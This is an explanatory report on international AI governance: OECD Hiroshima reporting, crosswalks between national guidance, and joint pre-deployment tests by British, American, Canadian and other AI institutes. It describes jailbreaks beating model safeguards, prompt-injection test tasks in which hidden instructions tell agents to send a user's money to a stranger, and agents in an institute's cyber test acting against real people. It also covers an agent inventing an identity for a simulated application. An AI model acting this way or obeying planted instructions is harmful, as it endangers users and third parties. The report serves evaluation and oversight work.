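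The more serious problem was a lack of evidence. Organisations described their red teams and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and often did not distinguish current practices from plans. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some companies under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller ones, because they could point to documents they had already published. Brookings receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's co-authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out, though these companies would not obviously have wanted the criticisms it made.

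Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's own study of the first 20 reports, was more favourable. In its summary, the OECD (2025) noted increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risks, with larger technology firms generally further ahead. The study can show that these firms reported more advanced practices, but not that they were safer. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noted that organisations in the same study often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, so some of the agreement between voluntary reports may come from a binding law.

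In the newest round, organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

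That gap matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous with access to a company's payment system. Readers of the first round would have struggled to measure it because the old form had no standard question about agents. The figures are only counts of what organisations chose to report. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* promises a fuller analysis, using reports received by 15 January 2027.

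### Matching national guidance

Companies in many countries answer the same questions on the reporting form. Governments have also tried to match their existing guidance, using tables called crosswalks. A crosswalk sets each term or recommendation in one country's guidance beside its nearest equivalent in another's, so a company that follows the first can see how much of the second it has already covered.

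The American document in these crosswalks is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a crosswalk between the framework and AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. In 2024, NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute matched the American framework to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, starting with the terminology and later covering the fuller content. The Japanese guidelines replaced three earlier sets and address developers, providers and business users of AI.

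The EU and the United States worked only on vocabulary. Through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum they set up in 2021, they published a joint list of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024. Like the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of risks, the list can prevent misunderstandings, but it does not commit anyone to a level of safety.

### Working through a row on safety

Safety is a good term to work through, because the American and Japanese documents use almost the same word for it.

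| | NIST framework | Japan's AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Safe | Safety |
| Meaning | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment | Businesses should not harm people's lives, bodies or property, and it is also important not to harm their minds or the environment |
| Who should act | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Developers, providers and business users |
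| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Suppose an American company sells a companion chatbot in the United States and Japan and worries that long conversations could reinforce a user's delusions. The Japanese text refers to harm to the mind, so the problem belongs under "safety". The NIST definition does not mention the mind, but a severe delusion endangers a person's health, so the problem belongs under "safe" as well. The company simulates 1,000 long conversations and finds that the chatbot reinforces a delusion in four of them. It can put the same test record in its American and Japanese files, without paying for a second study or wondering whether the two governments mean different things by safety.

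The row does not specify whether four in 1,000 is acceptable. NIST tells organisations to keep the remaining risk within a tolerance they choose themselves. A company that tolerates five cases in 1,000 could release the chatbot, while a company that tolerates one could not, and both would be following the guidance. The Japanese definition gives no number either. If Japan later made a limit of one in 1,000 compulsory, the terms would match as well as before, but the first company's release would be illegal in Japan and not in the United States.

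Guidelines with almost the same wording can lead to different work. Under Action 3 of the Hiroshima code, developers should publish a report on every significant new release and make it "sufficiently clear and understandable" for the businesses and people who use the system. Singapore's AI Verify has an item with almost the same wording about clarity, but a company using it ticks yes, no or not applicable, and can support its answer with records of what it told the relevant stakeholders, including correspondence. A developer that briefed its business customers in detail but published nothing could reasonably tick "yes" in Singapore without having done what the G7 recommends.

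The same limit applies when one of the documents is a law. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA compares version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. It reports that 80% of the form's questions relate to EU requirements, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly. That works out to about 46% of all the questions. A company that has already prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it for the form, but the OECD states that taking part in the Hiroshima process "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

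### What was still active in 2026

The Hiroshima reporting framework is active. It has a new form, reports from four organisations came out in November 2026, and the next analysis is under way. Governments are also still working on it. Canada produced a toolkit for small businesses after its 2025 G7 presidency, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published its guide for participants in June 2026.

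The crosswalks are still available, but there is little sign that governments are keeping them up to date. Japan revised its business guidelines in March 2025 and again in March 2026, so a crosswalk from 2024 matches a text that is two versions old. The American document has also become politically contested. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. The Hiroshima code, however, lists disinformation as a risk and the climate crisis as a problem developers should work on. Two governments' guidance can therefore diverge after being matched, without either government formally withdrawing.

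The joint EU-US list appears to be dormant. The April 2024 edition came out of the Trade and Technology Council's sixth ministerial meeting, apparently its last. Judging by CeSIA's comparison, outside researchers seem to have taken over some of the matching work from governments. They can update a table quickly but have no authority to commit a regulator to it.

### Is unverified reporting worth having?

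Supporters can point to the range of countries involved. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025, but American developers fill in the same form as companies in France, which has binding rules, and Japan, which relies mainly on guidance. Companies can do this without any parliament having to change a law. Bogen and colleagues count 57 countries and one region in a wider group that supports the Hiroshima Process, about twice the membership of the EU. The OECD (2026) also argues that matching the form to several risk management systems makes company practices more consistent around the world.

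Bogen and colleagues found that organisations from 13 of the supporting countries could not file because their governments did not meet the OECD's conditions. One was the United Arab Emirates, home of G42, which has published a safety framework. Another was Kenya, a founding member of the International Network of AI institutes.

The main objection is that companies assess themselves. A false report would look much like a true one, and a company that describes a red team gets the same listing whatever the team's size. The listing could even do harm if customers mistook it for a safety certificate, though the OECD says plainly that it is not one.

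Defenders reply first that publication is itself a form of checking, since rivals, journalists and former employees can compare a company's public claims with what it does. This works well for specific claims, such as OpenAI's statement that more than 100 outside testers examined its GPT-4o model before launch, but badly for most of what the reports contain. If a company promises to keep risks within a tolerance it has never disclosed, for example, nobody can tell whether it has broken that promise.

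The other reply is that filling in the form benefits the company itself. Bogen and colleagues describe how it can help an organisation work out who is responsible for what and find gaps in its policies. This is plausible, particularly for smaller firms that have never written their procedures down. It is less convincing for frontier developers, which already have long safety frameworks and can answer much of the form by linking to them.

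Some improvements would take little effort. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and what the auditor found. They also suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts. A stricter system would be harder to introduce while participation is voluntary. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports, and a company that expects a bad score can stop filing.

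Audit disclosure seems clearly worth adding, since a company with no audits to disclose could say so and still take part. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without showing that those procedures would catch a dangerous model. Someone outside the company has to test the model to establish that.

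## Testing partnerships between the UK, the US and Canada

Britain and the United States were early to set up public bodies for this kind of outside testing, announcing their AI Safety Institutes in November 2023. On 1 April 2024, they signed a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that records intentions without creating legal duties. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

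The promised joint test was modest, because the institutes could have run it on a publicly accessible model without a developer's help. The British summary does not mention access to unreleased models, although the British institute, AISI, said in announcing the agreement that the two would "share model access". Within seven months, they had gone beyond the minimum by testing a model before its release.

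### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested it for a limited period and gave the company their findings. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published four weeks after the release, covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and their staff worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

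For many tasks, the testers set the model up as an agent. They gave it a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer system, along with software tools and a record of what it had done so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command. The testing software ran the command in a sealed-off environment and added the result to the record, and the cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that staff first tried this on a practice set of tasks to fix faults in the set-up that made the model look weaker than it was. On tasks where a user could easily check the outcome, the testers could count a success if any of several attempts worked, since a real user could also keep trying.

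The table gives the main results. The figures in brackets are for the best of three comparison models already available: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly well below human experts; above them on some questions when the model could use specialist software | Not published |
| Cyberattacks | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | Solved 36% of challenges at "apprentice" level (29%) |
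| Software and AI development | Achieved 57% of the best human improvement to other AI models (48%) | Solved 66% of software engineering tasks (64%) and 47% of general reasoning tasks (35%) |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |

The upgraded Claude came out slightly behind in the American cyber test and ahead in the British one, but the American gap was a single challenge. Claude solved 13 of 40 (32.5%), against 14 (35%). With so few tasks, the standard error on the score is about seven percentage points. An official who saw only one country's figures might have misjudged whether Claude was better at hacking than its rivals. Together, the results give little reason to think it was much more dangerous than models already on sale.

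The institutes acknowledged that they had tuned their agents to work well with Claude. This made the institutes less likely to miss a jump in its abilities but could also exaggerate its lead. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might get more out of the model. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or suitable for release.

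That warning matters most for the safeguards. Two government institutes got past the model's protections, but neither had the power to stop its release, and Anthropic released it anyway. Earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems, so there was less reason to hold this one back.

### From o1 to Kimi K3

The second joint test, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. As in the first test, each institute ran independent tests, and the two gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. But US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered only biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, leaving out safeguards, where the institutes had found the clearest weakness in Claude.

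AISI's public list of its work includes no other test by the two countries alone until July 2026. Both belonged to the International Network, which ran multi-country tests in the meantime, and they may have exchanged unpublished results.

Each institute also published its own work. In November 2025, AISI reported on whether several Anthropic models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, behaved as intended. In spring 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The American body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), focused more on competition with China. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but lagged behind leading American models.

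UK AISI and CAISI worked together again to assess Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, after which anyone would be able to download and alter it. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in time to give other governments a rough idea of those capabilities before the weights were due.

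One of their tests used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% at turning the flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

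The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

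In 2024 the institutes had reported their findings separately, but they presented the Kimi K3 results as a single set, which suggests that their methods had grown closer. The test is weaker evidence about access, because the model was already public. Even so, the institutes probably needed help from American companies, since they tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

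### What lets governments share a result

A British tester who finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased American model cannot simply send the details to Washington or Ottawa. The UK-US agreement provides for sharing "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The contracts matter because both institutes get early access to models through agreements with developers. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026, and describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A developer might, for example, let an institute share a score but not the prompts that produced it. An institute that ignored such a condition might not get early access to the developer's next model.

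Governments have their own secrets to protect. AISI argues that state testers are uniquely able to use national security information in their evaluations. For example, an intelligence agency might know which step in making a weapon has defeated a particular group. Testing a model on that step would be far more informative than a public quiz, but the question and probably the score would be secret, so only people with security clearance could discuss them. According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Britain's lengthy and restrictive clearance process can exclude experts who have not lived in the country for long from classified discussions.

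The Five Eyes countries already have channels for exchanging secret information. Britain and Canada said in October 2026 that they would use these for "sensitive reporting" on AI security. The partnership has also issued public warnings, including a joint call in June 2026 for organisations to act on the fast-changing cyber risks from AI. Outsiders cannot tell how many test results, if any, move through the secret channels. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea are not members, so the five governments could share the most detailed evidence among themselves while these other close allies rely on separate arrangements or the public version.

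The public version may leave out a lot. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, noted in AISI's first months that the institute would not disclose detailed results or methods, because people could use them to manipulate the tests. AISI gave no reason for withholding its biology results on Claude. The American institute had used a public set of questions, so publishing its scores revealed little sensitive information.

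A developer that hands over an unreleased model also has to trust the government's security. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had restricted the agents' internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed its tests. AISI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing failure, but developers now have good reason to ask any institute how it will contain a model before they hand it over.

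### From safety to security in Britain

The partners' mandates have diverged since they signed their agreement. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, according to a note on AISI's *Fourth progress report*. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the new name reflected a "clearer, more focused remit".

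AISI's new name seems to have changed how the government presents the institute more than what the institute tests. Its publications since the change show no clear narrowing of focus. Hacking, biological risks and jailbreaks feature heavily, as one would expect from a security body, but AISI has also studied chatbots that flatter their users, how voters use AI to find political information, and how AI affects office workers' productivity. It still investigates whether models might sabotage safety research or become harder for humans to oversee, which were typical concerns of the "safety" field.

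The institute still has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading developers, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They call the institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but they think this voluntary arrangement has been under threat.

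### The American centre's two new names

The American institute has changed more. In June 2025, the Trump administration removed "safety" from its name, renaming it CAISI. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported that President Trump promised at the end of September 2026 to rename artificial intelligence. By 12 October, the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

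In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had no permanent head (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, had hired a director in April and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, was filling in. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although the United States has far more of the leading developers.

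CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped. The Kimi K3 assessment, which the institutes published in July and updated on 12 August, may therefore have been one of the last. The halt hurts allies that have no private arrangement with Washington more than it hurts Britain, but Britain can no longer point to a matching American result when a developer disputes one of its findings.

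Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relied on the news website The Information and described a more formal plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

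Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The administration has promised continued American leadership in AI and has asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, so it might not welcome a report that a leading American model is dangerous. Allies would find interference hard to detect because they often cannot repeat the test.

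Supporters of the arrangement argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both, because Trump has taken a largely hands-off approach to AI safety, and the rest of the government can easily ignore a centre with $10 million and an acting director. If CAISSI's staff can tell senior officials directly that a model worries them, their findings might have more effect than a published report would. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

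Political control alone does not discredit a testing body. AISI also belongs to a government department, and it has published unwelcome results, including its own failure. It is more concerning that CAISSI moved closer to the White House at about the time it stopped publishing. The critics' case would be much weaker if CAISSI resumed publishing and included unfavourable findings about American models. More influence in Washington would do little to reassure the allies if they could no longer see CAISSI's findings.

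### Canada's renewed partnership

Britain and Canada also announced cooperation on the science of AI safety in May 2024, and they renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes the aim as combining Canada's strength in AI research with Britain's experience of testing. The Canadian body is still called the AI Safety Institute.

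Under each of the announcement's three headings, the governments commit to doing some things and only to looking into others.

| Heading | What the governments say they will do | What they will only explore or identify |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Work together on AI security standards that are compatible with each other, so that good practices can gain recognition and spread | Priority areas for future work on common international standards |
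| Information-sharing | Improve their arrangements, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate, and share lessons on making society more resilient | Nothing |
| Technical cooperation | Hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks, evaluation methods and best practice | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

The commitments to share information have the firmest wording. If British testers found that a new American model could help someone attack a power grid, they would have a secure way to tell the Canadian government, although AISI's contract with the developer might limit the details they could share. Even the firm commitments have no deadlines, budgets or minimum number of exchanges, so it will be difficult to tell whether the governments have kept them.

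The UK and Canada list joint testing among the activities they will explore. This is a weaker written commitment than the UK and US institutes made in April 2024, when they said they intended to carry out at least one joint test. The UK-US agreement also described staff exchanges as something to "explore". These are harder to arrange than they sound, because a visiting scientist may need security clearance in the host country and permission from each developer to see its model.

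Britain has been building similar links with other allies. In May 2026, AISI reached an agreement with Australia's institute on evaluation practice and research findings, and the following month Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. The British institute is becoming a hub for countries with less access to the leading developers. This makes its own access more important, because much of the useful information it could give partners about unreleased models depends on companies continuing to cooperate.

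### Best practice without new powers

The work on standards with Canada fits a broader British plan. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with suitable transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day before the renewal with Canada, set out how the institute would contribute. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than some of the methods for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model, so a test shortly before release can come too late.

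AISI wants to work with developers and other governments on practices that cover the whole development process and could later inform formal technical standards. It names CAISSI as one of the technical authorities it has worked with, so the relationship has survived the changes in Washington, at least in principle. AISI is not asking for the power to impose these practices. This may be sensible, because it needs companies to keep giving it access voluntarily and the methods are probably still too new to fix in law.

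In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work but lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models for testing or to halt their deployment. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, and it recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Most of these developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so Britain would have to enforce such a duty mainly through their UK business, and a company could respond by releasing its models in the UK later or not at all.

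## The International Network's joint tests

Most of the AI institutes took no part in the UK-US tests of unreleased models. They work together through the International Network, which has concentrated on the more basic question of whether institutes in different countries get the same score when they give the same test to the same model. If the scores differ, a Korean official who receives a British result cannot tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the way the British tested it.

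The Network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) used the published reports to work out what each member did, and found no later exercise by October 2026.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led the exercise | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |
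| Also ran models | Nobody on record | Australia | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |
| Helped in other ways | Other members, unnamed | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |
| Models in the main tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed; all open-weight except one |
| Material | Maths, reading and general questions | 699 safety prompts in up to ten languages, plus hacking tests | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages, plus 119 hacking challenges |

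### The pilot on Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One contains school maths problems. Another contains questions about short passages, including some that the passage cannot answer, to test whether the model makes something up. The institutes knew these two were probably too easy to reveal anything new about Llama, but they mainly wanted to practise running a test together.

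Their scores are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, at first | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths, after joint debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading (a combined measure of accuracy and completeness) | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The first maths scores were surprisingly far apart, given that all three institutes showed Llama eight worked examples before each problem and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. The institutes exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of Llama's text and how much Llama could write before the software cut it off. After they dealt with both issues, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six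 points.

On the reading test, the British gave Llama basic instructions and no examples. The Americans told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and their score was more than nine points higher. Both scores are correct, but the British score is closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score is closer to what a determined user could get.

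Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba. However, the institute used English worked examples for every language, so some of the gap may have come from the test. The members discussed this and concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### Safety in ten languages

In the second exercise, the members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, with the help of native speakers to see whether their safeguards held up outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

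The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Members translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in these nine languages and English, and a third AI model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People who spoke the language then graded the answers, and their grade counted if they disagreed with the model.

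On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards in other languages generally lagged slightly behind English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In the Japanese institute's analysis, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, English surprisingly did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 14 points for one of the models.

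In several languages, the models would warn the user that a request was illegal or unethical and then partly fulfil it. The AI grader often accepted these answers because of the warning. It disagreed with the human graders in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

The figures for different languages are not fully comparable. The results come from a single run in each language, and many languages had few human graders, with only one for Telugu. Canada tested Cantonese on about 150 prompts, none of them jailbreaks, which could make the models look safer in Cantonese than they were. Vij and colleagues say the headline figures may exclude languages with partial translations.

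Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The tests used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each in English and ten in Korean, or 800 attempts in all. They also used 13,000 prompts from a benchmark that France had developed internally, running each prompt ten times. The Network published these sample sizes but no scores. By sharing an internal benchmark, France gave up some control over who sees the questions.

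### Agents that handle money and passwords

The third exercise tested AI agents. The European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The Network published first results around its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full account, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, in January 2026. They warn that test results were not the primary focus, because the members mainly wanted to learn how to test agents.

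Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: the previous exercise's list without Cantonese and Malay, but with Hindi. Model A was a larger closed-weight model, meaning that outsiders cannot download it, and Model B was a smaller open-weight one. The tasks came in three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
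- The user makes an innocent request, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should do the job and ignore the instruction.
- The request is innocent but has a trap in it. A file of tweets to post might include a password, which the agent should leave out or ask about.

Two other models graded each agent's whole record of reasoning and actions, and then people did the same. Model A passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B passed 14% to 35% and averaged 23%. The AI graders disagreed with the human ones in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter.

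An agent failed a task if it did something dangerous, refused an innocent request or could not work the tools, so Model B's pass rate of 23% does not mean that it acted dangerously in the other 77% of tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Model B did eight points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information, which the Canadian institute attributed to the model being worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

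The tools were simulations, so no agent could move real money, and some agents noticed that the tools weren't real. One made up an identity and used it in a simulated application for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases for Model A in English and five for Model B.

Britain led the hacking tests. British, Australian and EU testers ran two open-weight models, Models E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier challenges called InterCode. They ran each challenge ten times, then repeated the tests, changing one setting at a time. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of InterCode and 11% of Cybench, while Model F solved about 57% and 8%. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than any setting the testers changed.

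The United States did not take part in this exercise, although the testers used an American implementation of Cybench. In 2026, two members continued joint testing without the rest. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes' *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can do routine work, such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data. In a June report, the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) explained that the subject came from the 2025 exercise, in which agents had struggled with private data even when nobody was attacking them.

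### How two institutes come to disagree

Two institutes that agree to run the same tasks on the same model still have to make a series of choices before either has a score. The joint exercises give some idea of how much each choice matters.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the pilot's reading test but a smaller one in the hacking tests. Model F's score on InterCode fell from 56.5% to 50.8% when the testers added a worked example, and Model E's fell from 67.5% to 62% when they added instructions to reason. When Seah and colleagues analysed all the variations together, the prompt had no significant effect. An institute therefore cannot assume that a prompt that helped in one test will help in another.

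If the institutes work in different languages, they also need to translate the tasks, which can change them. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Good translators also change some details on purpose. When Singapore translated Kenya's fraud tasks into Hindi, it replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic for an Indian user but also slightly different from the original.

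Countries can differ in law as well as language. A prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test whether models would help with copyright violations. The Canadian graders pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping a Canadian user copy it would not have violated copyright.

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and then picks one partly at random. The testers also varied the "temperature", the setting that controls how random this choice is. As they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different commands on InterCode, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, perhaps because its other settings ruled out the least likely words. (Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing summary, but they consistently identify Model E as the more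 sensitive one in their detailed analysis.) South Korea found no significant effect of temperature on Model A's safety scores, so the effect varies with the model and the test.

An agent's score also depends on its tools and on whether the practice computer works properly. Removing one tool made only a small difference overall, because the agents found ways around it. For example, when they lost the tool for running Python programs, they ran Python from the command line. Faults in the set-up could matter more. The instructions for one InterCode challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of these challenges were still solvable, but an institute that repaired the faults first would probably report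 higher scores.

The institutes then have to decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. An institute that reports the average success rate would give it 20%. If another institute counts the challenge as solved when any of ten independent attempts works, the model's chance of success is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. The choice matters in practice because Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode challenges in some attempts but not others. When the American and British institutes tested Claude, they sometimes counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked, but the average is a better guide for a company that needs an agent to work every time.

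The Japanese institute compared the AI grader's decisions with those of its own staff on 400 answers in Japanese from each model.

| | Unacceptable according to the AI grader | Unacceptable according to people | Missed by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 | 81 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 30 | 19 |

The human graders agreed with the AI grader on every answer it marked unacceptable, but the AI grader missed about half of the unacceptable answers from Model 1 and nearly two thirds of those from Model 2. An institute that relied on the AI grader would report that 90% of Model 1's answers were acceptable, compared with 80% for one that used human graders.

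Human graders are not a perfect standard either. A French and an English grader read similar answers about how someone might disable copyright protection, and only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to be usable. In the second exercise, the graders could see what the AI grader had decided, which may have influenced them. In the third, the members put the AI grades on a separate sheet. This may be one reason the human graders disagreed with the AI grades more often, and the greater difficulty of judging agents may be another.

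Graders sometimes cannot classify an answer, and someone must then decide whether to count it. Seah and colleagues report Model A's English pass rate as 57% in their section on Farsi but 60% in their section on French. They do not explain the difference, but different handling of unclassifiable answers might account for it.

### When a five-point gap could be chance

Even if two institutes made all these choices in the same way, they could get different scores by luck. Suppose the first gives a model 200 tasks and it passes 120, or 60%. The tasks are only a sample of all the similar tasks the institute could have used, so the score has a standard error:

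√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, either way, so the result is compatible with a true pass rate from about 53% to 67%.

The second institute draws its own 200 tasks from the same pool, and the model passes 110, or 55%. Its interval runs from about 48% to 62%. The gap between the two scores is 5 points, but both are uncertain, so the gap has a larger standard error than either:

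√(0.035² + 0.035²) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

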